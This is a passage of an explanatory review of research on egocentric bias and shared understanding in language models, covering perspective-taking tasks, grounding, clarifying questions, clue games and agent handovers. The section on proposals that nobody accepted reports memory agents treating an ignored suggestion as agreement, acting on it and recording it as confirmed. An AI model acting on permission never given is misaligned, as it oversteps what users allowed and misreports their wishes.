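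Guo and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks, and so is referring only to visible ones. The error almost vanished in every model that had been sensitive to the question, as the last column of the table shows. Each half of the sentence helped by itself, but less reliably. When told only that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks, GPT-5.6 Luna still listed the visible blocks correctly and then chose the hidden one in 16.3 percent of answers. A prompt has to specify both what someone knows and whose view their words refer to, because stating the first leaves the second open.

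With the added sentence, the six GPT models moved the right block between 53 and 96 percent of the time. In most of the remaining errors, they moved the visible block with the highest number painted on it, apparently because they took "largest" to refer to the numbers. That misreading comes from labelling the blocks with digits and has nothing to do with perspective.

### How much of the error is egocentric

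Both studies tested GPT-5.5, and their results are hard to reconcile. When Zhang and colleagues asked it only which block to move, it was right in none of 12 scenes. Asking about visibility first raised its score to 10 of 12. Guo and colleagues asked it much the same question, and it was right 93 percent of the time, but asking about visibility first lowered its score to 80 percent.

Guo and colleagues point out that the studies differ in their scenes, their wording and how the models had to name a block, and say that their data can't show which difference matters. Reasoning might also matter, since the models in the first study answered straight away, while those in the second used a medium reasoning setting. A model that answers straight away may work out the director's view only if a question prompts it to. One that reasons first may do so unprompted, as Qwen3.8-27B did in 751 of 800 answers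 without the visibility question, and then the question can only mislead it. This would explain why the effect reversed, but neither study tests it.

Most of the errors that Guo and colleagues recorded were not mistakes about what the director could see. In one batch, GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden block 725 times, and in 663 of those answers it had correctly listed what was visible to the director.

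Once the clarifying sentence had removed the ambiguity from the prompt, the GPT models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B chose the hidden block a total of 281 times. In 280 of those answers, they had also listed the block as visible to the director. These were real access errors, since the models were wrong about what the director could see, perhaps because they had misread the picture. Such errors made up 1 or 2 percent of answers for most of the GPT models, 8 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 18 percent for Muse Glimmer-30B.

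So the models' choices can still be described as egocentric, but egocentrism is a much weaker explanation of why they made them. The wording of the task doesn't entirely excuse them. A dinner companion doesn't need to be told that people ask for glasses they can see, and a model that needs to be told will sometimes hand over the wrong thing. But diners don't usually ask their companions who can see what before requesting a glass, and without such questions five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block less than 7 percent of the time.

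It isn't clear how far this criticism applies to the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues' seven zeros came from a prompt with no visibility question, so that question can't have caused them. An unclear request might still have caused them, but neither paper tests this by adding the clarifying sentence to those 12 scenes.

Older models also had trouble with hidden objects. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on a 16-slot version of the task, with instructions such as "the topmost" or "the rightmost" object of some kind "from my point of view". The reasoning model o3 was right 97 percent of the time when no hidden object fitted the description, and 37 percent when one did. GPT-4o fell from 45 to 13 percent. The pattern was similar when the grid was laid out in text, so poor vision doesn't explain it.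 The o3 result also shows that a model can reason before it answers and still fail. The instructions even mentioned the director's point of view, although a model could take that phrase to refer only to left and right. These models are now well behind the best ones, and the figures don't show how many of the wrong answers were the hidden object.

### Turning a picture in the mind

Some tests of egocentric bias instead measure whether a model can work out how an object looks from another position. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 103 models a photograph of a card that reads "81", with a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey sees. The right answer was "18", because the monkey sees the card rotated 180 degrees. The models gave the camera's view, "81", in 75.88 percent of all answers and the right one in 9 percent. Guessing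 among the four options would have been right 25 percent of the time.

The scoring is open to question because Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back. From there, a monkey would see a blank card, or mirror writing if the ink showed through.

Even with a better card, this puzzle would be a poor test of whether a model recognizes what someone doesn't know, because the monkey isn't missing any information. The model has to work out how the same characters look from another angle, and it can fail at that even when it recognizes that the monkey's view is different. Wang and colleagues tested these abilities separately in 24 of the models. On average, the models recognized that the two views differed 90.4 percent of the time, rotated the characters correctly 26.1 percent of the time when no monkey was involved, and solved the full puzzle 10.3 percent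 of the time. Models that were better at rotation did better on the puzzle (a correlation of 0.75), but recognizing that the views differed was almost uncorrelated with puzzle performance (0.01).

Prunty and colleagues' results also show that a model can do well at one of the two skills and badly at the other. Someone facing the director has to swap left and right to follow "the leftmost", but not "the topmost". The swap lowered o3's score only from 85 to 77 percent, whereas a hidden object had lowered it by 60 points. o4-mini's score fell much further with the swap, from 76 to 11 percent.

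In the first example, the airline's chatbot needs only one of these skills. It has to take into account that the customer hasn't seen the fare rules, but it doesn't have to work out how they look from the customer's position, because they look the same from every angle.

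## Taking possible shared knowledge for established shared knowledge

The partition in the Director Task determines who can see what, but in ordinary conversation, two people can both have access to a fact without it being shared knowledge. Suppose the airline emails its fare rules to every customer. The customer asking for a refund could look up class C, but may never have opened the email. If the chatbot simply says that class C is non-refundable, it treats a fact the customer could know as one the two of them have already established.

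### How a fact becomes shared

"Grounding" is psychologists' term for building common ground. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) uses the definition from Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who describe grounding as reaching a mutual belief that is good enough for the purpose at hand. What one person proposes becomes shared once the other gives enough evidence of having understood and accepted it.

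Suppose someone texts a friend, "Meet me at the side entrance," and the friend replies, "The one by the bike racks?" A "yes" confirms that they mean the same door, and "no, the one on Mill Street" corrects the misunderstanding before anyone goes to the wrong one. If the friend had replied only "OK", that would be weaker evidence that they meant the same door, because the friend could say it with the wrong door in mind. Both people may know that the building has two side entrances, but that doesn't tell either of them which one the other means.

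People skip much of this work when they already have a lot in common. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) explain that Clark separated common ground that comes from belonging to the same community, such as a profession, from common ground that comes from joint experience. A chatbot and a new user have no joint experience. In an earlier study, they looked at a sample of conversations between Google's Meena chatbot and users who had no instructions about what to discuss. Almost all of it was small talk, as were chats between randomly paired Google employees in a similar setting. This suggests that the small talk was due to the lack of context rather than to the chatbot.

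### Which parked van?

In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) tested whether vision-language models can tell when two people have reached a shared understanding. They used conversations from the HCRC MapTask, a collection published in 1991, in which a "giver" describes a route on a map to a "follower", who tries to reproduce it on another map. Neither can see the other's map, and the maps differ. Some landmarks appear on only one map, some have different names, and some appear twice on one map and once on the other.

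One giver's map shows two parked vans, and the follower's map shows only the lower one. When the giver says "the parked van", meaning the upper one, the follower takes it to be the lower one. The phrase fits the follower's map, so the follower has no reason to suspect a problem, and the conversation can continue smoothly while the two are in different places on their maps. Asking "The one near the top?" would have exposed the mistake.

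The collection contains 13,077 phrases that refer to landmarks, from 128 conversations. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) had already used a language model, following a fixed scheme, to label what each person took each phrase to mean. The two people meant the same landmark in 72.1 percent of cases. In 26.0 percent they hadn't settled on one yet, for instance because the giver was still asking whether the follower had such a landmark. They settled on different landmarks, as with the van, in only 239 cases (1.8 percent). Some of the model's labels are probably wrong.

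In the 2026 experiment, a model read the conversation with one phrase marked and answered yes or no to whether both people meant the same landmark. Li and colleagues ran the most conditions on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows its results when it was given the conversation from the start to the end of the passage containing the phrase.

| What the model received besides the conversation | Right on matched cases | Right on unmatched cases | Answered yes |
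|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.0% | 67.7% | 51.5% |
| Both maps | 82.2% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| Giver's map only | 87.9% | 43.6% | 79.1% |
| Follower's map only | 87.2% | 40.8% | 79.4% |
| Landmark names, as text | 75.6% | 53.3% | 67.5% |
| Names and differences between the maps, as text | 81.0% | 52.8% | 71.6% |
| Two blank images | 22.0% | 91.0% | 18.4% |
| Maps with landmarks from an unrelated pair | 22.2% | 88.4% | 19.3% |

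Adding both maps made the model much better at recognising a match and worse at recognising the lack of one. Text descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect, and blank images had the opposite effect, so the effect comes from what the maps contain, not from the presence of pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treats a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the two people have agreed on it. The results with blank and unrelated maps fit this reading, since a model that can't find the parked van on the maps would tend to answer no, whatever the two people had said.

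Most of the drop in accuracy came from cases the two people hadn't settled yet, where the share of right answers fell from 69.1 to 52.3 percent. For outright misunderstandings, which include the parked van, having both maps made no significant difference. The model was right 47.3 percent of the time without them and 45.6 percent with them. Even with a written list of the differences, including which landmarks appeared twice, it was right in only 36.8 percent of these cases.

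### Better judgment or a readier yes

A simpler explanation is that the maps made the model more likely to answer yes in general, which would raise its accuracy on matched cases and lower it on unmatched ones. Without maps, the model answered yes 51.5 percent of the time, far below the true rate of 72.1 percent. With both maps, it answered yes 72.7 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the true rate, so it seems odd to call this over-predicting agreement.

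Besides making the model say yes more often, the maps made it somewhat better at telling matched cases from unmatched ones. Without maps, it said yes to 59.0 percent of matched cases and 32.3 percent of unmatched ones, a gap of 26.7 points. With both maps, it said yes to 82.2 and 48.2 percent, a gap of 34.0 points. It still wasn't good at telling them apart. Its accuracy with both maps was 73.7 percent, while answering yes every time would have scored 72.1 percent.

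Li and colleagues rely most on the model's confidence. With both maps, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was about 9 percentage points on matched cases and 40 on unmatched ones, which they take as evidence of more than a shifted threshold. But the model's confidence averaged 91 percent, and it was right on 52 percent of unmatched cases. If it was about equally confident in every case, the mismatch of roughly 40 points is the difference between those two numbers, and the confidence figures add little to the accuracy figures.

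The single-map results are better evidence. The follower's map alone doesn't show what is on the giver's map, so it gives less reason to assume a match than both maps together. Yet the model answered yes more often with only the follower's map, about 7 percentage points above the true rate. In the misunderstood cases, it was right only 25.5 percent of the time.

It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Li and colleagues tested five, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Maps also made Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B answer yes more often, but made Qwen3-VL-4B do so less often. Gemma-3-12B's rate rose only from 10.7 to 23.1 percent, so it was far from over-predicting agreement. All five models had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, which may matter a good deal, given how differently GPT-5.5 scored in the two Director Task studies.

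The models were also overhearers. People who overhear a conversation understand it less well than the participants, partly because they can't stop the speakers and ask which van they mean. The experiment shows that some small models judge agreement badly when they overhear a conversation, but not whether a model in the follower's place would have asked for clarification.

### Answering instead of checking

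A chatbot can ask questions to find out what its listener knows. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often an early one, GPT-3.5, did so. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They compared its messages with what the person had written, looking for three grounding acts: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see".

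GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 percent less likely than human messages to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions appeared in 27.9 percent of human messages and 10.8 percent of GPT-3.5's. Clarifying questions appeared in 3.1 percent of human messages and none of GPT-3.5's. When one person wrote that their friends were upset about their new job, the human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the job. GPT-3.5's reply contained sympathy and some advice about communication.

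Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted acknowledgements. A message counted only if it did nothing but acknowledge, so "I understand" followed by a paragraph of advice did not count. This rule penalises long replies, whether or not they take the listener's understanding for granted.

Shaikh and colleagues also asked where the gap comes from. Developers commonly train a chatbot first to imitate example replies, and then on pairs of replies with one marked as better, a stage called preference training. Someone comparing two replies to the same message may well prefer the one that answers right away. In UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic collection of such pairs, 13.8 percent of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of the rejected ones.

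To test the effect, the researchers put an open model, Mistral 7B, through both imitation and preference training, saving ten versions during each stage. They measured how closely each version's use of grounding acts matched where human supporters had used them. Imitation made no clear difference. Preference training made the match steadily worse for all three acts, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89 between the amount of training and the match.

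According to the paper's abstract, preference training also reduces the number of grounding acts, but the Mistral results don't really support that. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of messages, but clarifying questions rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent and acknowledgements from 12.1 to 19.1 percent. In a separate set of Llama 7B models trained on human preferences, the rates of grounding acts fell by an average of 7 or 12 percent, depending on the training method, while the match with people fell by around 40 percent. So there is decent evidence that preference training made these models worse at judging when to check, but weaker evidence that it made them check less.

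### What users do when the model doesn't ask

The 2023 experiment put a model's words into conversations between people, while *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied real conversations between people and chatbots. It used 55,344 from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats, and 13,100 from Bing Chat. For comparison, it also used 490 from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled the grounding acts, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a small sample.

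Chatbot users reworded their request or corrected a misunderstanding in roughly a fifth of their turns, compared with at most 7 percent for people talking to a human assistant. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was such a correction rose from 12 percent at the start to 30 percent if the previous turn had been one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but some requests are harder than others, which would produce runs of corrections even if no failure caused the next.

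The study's best-known finding is that models were three times less likely to clarify than humans. The humans in that comparison are the chatbots' users, who clarified in 6 percent of their turns, and the models in 2 percent. But the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2 percent of their turns. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between asking for help and giving it as much as the difference between people and models. MultiWOZ requests may also have needed less clarifying.

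The difference in follow-up questions is harder to explain away. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Giving extra information can also be a way to handle uncertainty about what someone wants, but it leaves the user to find the relevant part. The chatbots also often acknowledged what users said, and this study counted acknowledgements even when more text followed. A reply can open with "I understand" and then answer the wrong question, so an acknowledgement does not establish common ground.

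Shaikh and colleagues built Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from the WildChat data. They reasoned that some requests are so vague that any direct answer will lead to trouble, so they trained a forecaster to predict what a user would do next from the user's message alone. They then kept messages for which the forecast had been correct and most confident. One reads "I need to remove a heart", which could refer to a heart in a photograph, a program or a patient. The right response to a message like that is a clarifying question. Other messages need a follow-up question, and well-specified ones need a plain answer.

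Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly ever asked for clarification. On average, they asked 2.0 percent of the time when the forecast was that the user would have to correct the model, and 3.1 percent of the time when the forecast was that something would need disambiguating. They were right on 96.1 percent of the messages that needed no question, but a model that almost never asks questions will easily score well on those messages.

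These scores show that the models seldom asked for clarification, but they are a less reliable measure of how often the models should have asked. "What causes tailbone pain?" is among the messages that supposedly call for clarification, but a list of common causes seems a good reply, and many users would find it more useful than a question. The forecaster was also weak overall, scoring 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

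### Whether the gap has narrowed

A newer benchmark, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by removing information from 250 complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article". The researchers know exactly what they removed, and a simulated user reveals it only if the model asks.

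On these stripped-down requests, such as "Help me work on this article", GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6 percent. Four open models asked between 1.2 and 3.6 percent of the time. A milder version removed only the goal and kept the details, as in "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". GPT-5.4 asked about just 1.6 percent of those, which seems reasonable, since most readers would guess that the user wants a summary. The stripped-down requests give much less information about what the user wants.

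So the gap hasn't closed, at least for these models, which are no longer the newest. It may have narrowed a little, but the evidence is thin. Rates of 4 to 11 percent are higher than the 2 or 3 percent on Rifts, though the two benchmarks use different messages and scoring. The only model tested on both, Llama 3.1 8B, asked questions about roughly 1 percent of the unclear messages in each. This suggests that the newer benchmark doesn't prompt more questions by itself, but the comparison rests on one small, old model.

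Only the user has the missing information, and users also overestimate what the model knows. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found that more than half of 5,000 real requests left out something critical, and they suggest that users assume the model shares context it doesn't have. If the user assumes the model knows what the article is for, and the model answers as though it did, the purpose won't come up.

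The models may be guessing without noticing the gap. When the researchers added an instruction encouraging one of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask questions, it asked for clarification on 47.2 percent of the vaguest requests. The researchers take this as confirmation of an ability that training had suppressed. But with the same instruction, the model also asked for clarification on 42.8 percent of the complete requests. The instruction made it ask more often but didn't make it much better at telling when to ask, although further training on the task did teach it the difference.

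Clarifying questions take up the user's time, and they may also make the user more likely to miss errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that answering a clarifying question makes people feel understood, so that they check the eventual answer less carefully. That answer can still be wrong even when the model and the user agree on what the user wants.

### Proposals that nobody accepted

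An assistant that remembers past conversations can make this mistake long after a conversation has ended. Suppose it offers to decline all future sales pitches on the user's behalf. The user might say "yes, do that", or might ignore the offer. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, both of them can see the offer in the history either way, but the assistant has permission to decline the pitch only if the user said yes.

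Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios of this kind for *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* and placed them in histories of 18 sessions spread over several months. In each pair of histories, the user accepted the proposal in one and ignored it in the other. An agent scored on a pair only if it acted in the first case and asked in the second, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero.

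Given the entire history, four small, inexpensive models got between 3 and 14 percent of the pairs right. The best score with any of the four memory systems tested was 23 percent. The agents were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if the assistant had suggested it and been ignored than if nobody had mentioned it. The two cases differ only in whether the proposal appears in the history, so this is good evidence that the models treated an unanswered suggestion as something like an agreement.

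Stored memories can make this worse by leaving out how the user responded to a proposal. Chen and colleagues examined the notes of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents saved a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 percent of the time. A model that reads such a note later cannot tell that the user never agreed.

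The agents did badly even with the full history, so losing the evidence isn't the only problem. DeepSeek-Flash, using its reasoning mode, got 16 percent of the pairs right from the full history. When the researchers gave it a list of the proposals and whether the user had accepted each one, it got 73 percent right. When the list left out whether the user had accepted them, it got only 7 percent right. The model could mostly act on an agreement that someone else had identified, but it rarely identified one from the conversation.

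Real users are less clear than the ones in these scenarios. In WildChat, 24.3 percent of assistants' proposals got no response, and another 41.3 percent got only implicit acceptance, as when a user carries on as if the proposal were agreed. Chen and colleagues found that agents responded to these two cases in much the same way. A person might also struggle to tell them apart, but could ask if unsure before turning anyone down.

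## Instructions, clues and explanations the listener cannot use

Someone on the phone tells a lost delivery driver to "turn left at the café", which is right for a driver coming down the street but wrong for one coming up it. Both want the parcel to arrive, and the driver hears every word, but the instruction doesn't help. Researchers have looked for this failure in language models that give directions, rate exam questions, offer clues in a word game or pass work to other agents. Messages can also fail because the listener is bad at the task or because the speaker never had the information, and many published figures don't separate these causes.

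### Guiding a partner who can't see far

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, had a model guide a partner with poor eyesight through a simulated home. The model, or "leader", received a list of every object in the scene and its coordinates, while the partner, or "follower", received only the objects within two metres and a 90-degree field of view. The follower had 30 steps to get within a metre of a target such as an apple. The 100 tasks were set in kitchens, bathrooms, living rooms and bedrooms, each with a walkable path of more than 1.5 metres to the target.

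The leader found the target in 35 percent of episodes, but the pair succeeded in only 17 percent. Baek and colleagues conclude that about half of the workable plans failed because the leader didn't allow for what the follower could see, and they call this the curse of knowledge.

Their own control runs make that hard to accept. An agent with full sight, working alone and so needing no instructions, reached the target in only 16 percent of episodes. The follower did about as well, so poor navigation could account for the whole gap. The 35 percent is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it in one place as the leader perceiving the target and in another as the leader walking to it. If it means perceiving, the gap compares seeing the target with reaching it. If it means walking, the leader succeeded about twice as often as the lone agent with full sight, and the paper doesn't explain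 why.

An agent with the follower's poor eyesight and no leader succeeded in 11 percent of episodes, so the leader's help added six successes per 100 tasks. Chance might produce a difference that small. When the researchers reran 91 tasks with a limit of 60 steps, the agent with poor eyesight succeeded in seven that it had failed before, but six of those took fewer than 30 steps. In those six, it did better on a second try without needing the extra time.

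The best evidence that the leader misjudges its listener is in the conversation logs. In one, the leader tells the follower that the apple is directly to its left, and the follower walks into a wall, because "left" was relative to the leader's starting position. Baek and colleagues report that egocentric errors like this were the main type of failure in the logs they checked and that followers rarely ignored a valid instruction, but they give no counts. They describe this episode twice, and in the other account the leader's command is "Move Forward".

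A single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both leader and follower. It had both lists of objects in its input when it wrote the leader's instructions, so its mistakes can't be due to missing information about what the follower saw.

The paper also contrasts two ways of working together. With "push", the leader gives instructions and the follower carries them out. With "pull", the follower checks each instruction against its own view and asks a question if there is a mismatch, such as when the leader mentions a sofa the follower can't see. Baek and colleagues conclude that pull works better, but they don't report a success rate for each. Their evidence is that followers asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful episodes and 0.99 in failed ones, while leaders gave about 25 instructions in both.

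Questions may well help, and chatbots' failure to ask them causes problems in other settings. But a follower near a recognisable landmark might be more likely both to ask a useful question and to reach the apple. Running the same 100 tasks with questions switched off would show whether asking helps. Giving the follower directions from a route planner that tracks which way the follower is facing would show how many of the failures are due to the follower.

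### Judging what students find hard

Exam writers and tutors need to predict where learners will go wrong. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions that real students had already answered. They then correlated each model's difficulty ranking with the students' results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows the correlations for six of the models and the average for all 21. The SAT is a US college admission test.

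| Model | US medical licensing exam | Cambridge English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
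| All 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The table doesn't really support The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, which attributes these low figures to the models being too capable to see where learners struggle. The five models with the lowest average correlations were all among the six that answered the fewest questions correctly, so up to a point, more capable models judged difficulty better. Above that point, greater ability didn't reliably help. GPT-5 ranked the medical questions better than any other model, but the maths questions worse than all but two.

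A low correlation isn't evidence of the curse, because a model that rated every question too easy by the same amount would still rank them correctly and score 1. The better evidence is that the models' ratings bunched at the easy end of the scale, which means the models expected students to do better than the students did. The models also saw the correct answer to every question before rating it, much as Camerer and colleagues' traders saw the true earnings. To find out how much seeing the answers distorted the ratings, researchers would need to have the same models rate the questions without them.

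Li, Chen and colleagues base their claim about the curse on which questions the models could answer. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70.4 percent were answered correctly by over 90 percent of the models. They also ranked each exam's questions by their difficulty for the 21 models, and these rankings had correlations of 0.13 to 0.39 with student difficulty. The researchers describe these correlations as worse than those for the models' explicit ratings, but in each exam the correlation is almost the same as for the average model's ratings.

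The researchers then told the models to answer as a weak student would. Scores typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent, and GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8 to 91.5 percent. The researchers attribute this to models being unable to set aside answers they know. But they deliberately included little in the prompts about what a weak student is like, and acting as a weak student is a different skill from predicting that student's mistakes.

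Asking the models to rate difficulty from the viewpoints of weak, average and strong students did help once the researchers averaged the ratings, and GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to averaging out noise, since any one viewpoint was as likely to hurt as to help.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had more success with simulated students. Its models played students at four skill levels. The results differed between levels as test designers would expect, and they reliably predicted how difficult questions were. Most of the models that were weaker at maths made better simulated students. This may be because, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) suggests, a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few mistakes to separate hard questions from easy ones. A very weak model's mistakes, however,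 may be unrelated to those students make. Strength can therefore be a handicap when a model has to imitate a learner, though not when it only has to rate the question. Extra training may reduce this handicap. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports encouraging results from the larger of the models it trained for the task, though they were not reliable enough for important exams.

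Predicting *which* mistake students will make is harder. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, simulated students' most common wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31 to 47 percent of questions, not much better than chance. This matters more to a tutor than to an exam writer. A tutor who knows that students struggle to add fractions, but not that many of them add the denominators, may explain the wrong step.

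### One clue for several words

In the board game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a number, and a partner tries to pick that many of their team's words from a grid of 25. Only the clue-giver knows which words belong to the team. To point to "lion" and "chick", the clue-giver might say "animal, 2", unless "worm" is also in the grid and belongs to the other team. A team that picks the one word marked as the assassin loses immediately.

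Many programs play both roles, as in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (2025). This has the same weakness as testing a hint on a copy of the model that wrote it. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) also paired different programs in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, with 100 games per pairing and no opposing team. Four of the programs in the table are language models. Word2Vec and GloVe are older programs that represent each word as a list of numbers and treat words with similar numbers as related.

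| Clue-giver | Words per clue | Games lost with a copy of itself | Games lost with a different partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.6 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 22% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.3 | 8% | 12% |
| Word2Vec | 1.5 | 0% | 22% (GloVe) |
| GloVe | 1.7 | 0% | 24% (Word2Vec) |

For the language models, the last column is an average over the three other models. The older programs never lost when paired with copies of themselves, but they lost almost a quarter of their games with each other because each one's clues depended on associations that only its copy was sure to share. The language models lost about as often with other models (17 percent) as with copies of themselves (15 percent). Their losses depended more on how many words they tried to link with each clue than on their partner. Of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to link the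 most words and lost most often.

These language models may have chosen clues that would work for many different listeners. They may also have learned much the same associations from much the same text, in which case a different model is nearly a copy of the one giving the clues. Pairing the models with people would help to separate these explanations, but there is little evidence from such pairings. Stephenson and colleagues report that earlier word-number programs often gave clues that were nonsense to people, although a similar program guessed them correctly. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* (2024) describes a later method of scoring clues that made the intended words easier for people to find.

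There is better evidence about how models interpret people's clues. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) used records of the board game Concept, in which a player conveys an idea by choosing from a fixed set of clues. People guessed the idea more than 90 percent of the time. Seven language models had trouble working out what the clue-giver meant, and didn't revise their first interpretation when further clues arrived. Models also did worse than untrained people in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*. A model that misreads people's clues may also misjudge how people will interpret its own, though neither result shows how often people understand a model's clues.

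People don't all make the same associations either. *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) gives the example of "boot", which a British speaker may use for the storage space in a car and an American will probably take as footwear. The study used records of 794 games of Codenames Duet, a cooperative version of Codenames, played by 153 people who had also answered questions about their background. The human pairs won 199 of these games and lost 595 (USC Viterbi, *Codenames Duet*, 2023), so a failed clue doesn't by itself mean that something is wrong with the speaker.

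White and colleagues trained simulated guessers on the choices of particular groups, such as players with the same level of education, and tested them on players who weren't in the training data. A guesser trained on players with postgraduate degrees matched that group's choices about 9 percentage points more often than one trained on everyone else. They found similar gaps when they grouped players by country or political views. The study had only 153 players, so some of these groups are small.

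They then built a clue-giver that starts out uncertain about its partner's background. It has a separate listener model for each group, and after each guess it estimates which group was most likely to have made it. If the partner responds to "boot" by choosing "sock", the American listener model becomes more plausible, and the clue-giver picks a next clue that an American listener should understand. In Rational Speech Act terms, the speaker chooses among several versions of L(m|u) instead of assuming only one. White and colleagues report that this clue-giver won significantly more games than their baseline. However, all the partners were simulated, and the clue-giver already had a listener model for each group. It could not adapt in this way to a group for which it had no model.

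### Work passed to another agent

Many AI systems now split a job between an orchestrator, which plans the work, and sub-agents, which carry out parts of it. A sub-agent often sees only what the orchestrator writes to it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the orchestrator's messages leave out something essential. Models had to build business tools, such as one that checks contracts against company policy. The orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then delegated the programming.

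The orchestrator's system prompt specified that any attached file would arrive in a field called "file_data". In one case, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 told the programmer only that the document's text would be whatever was in the input. The programmer guessed other field names, so the finished tool never received the contract it was supposed to check.

The same thing happened in 29 of 292 builds (9.9 percent), counting only cases where the orchestrator had the field's name and didn't pass it on. Srivastava and colleagues separated these from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the information and cases where the programmer had it and made a mistake anyway, which might otherwise look like failures of communication. The real figure for lost context could be higher, because the researchers could only check details whose presence or absence in the messages and code was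 clear.

Only three of the seven tasks involved attachments, and in those the rate was 23 percent. It varied a lot between models:

| Model | Builds in which the field name was lost (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never failed to read an attachment when they worked in their makers' own coding tools, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. So these models could handle the field when they knew its name, and the loss came from the handover between agents.

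This is close to the airline chatbot's mistake, since the missing detail was in the orchestrator's system prompt, which the programmer couldn't see. But nobody asked the orchestrators what they thought the programmer knew. They may have assumed the programmer had the specification, which would be an access error, or they may have lost track of a small detail in a long job. Srivastava and colleagues favour the second explanation but haven't tested it. Most of the losses (24 of 29) came from the contract-checking task, whose specification had no separate section on the input format. Without that reminder, the orchestrators may have been less likely to pass the format on.

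*AOrchestra* (2026) found that sub-agents did best when they got a selection from the orchestrator's history, rather than the whole history or only an instruction. The test covered only 50 tasks.

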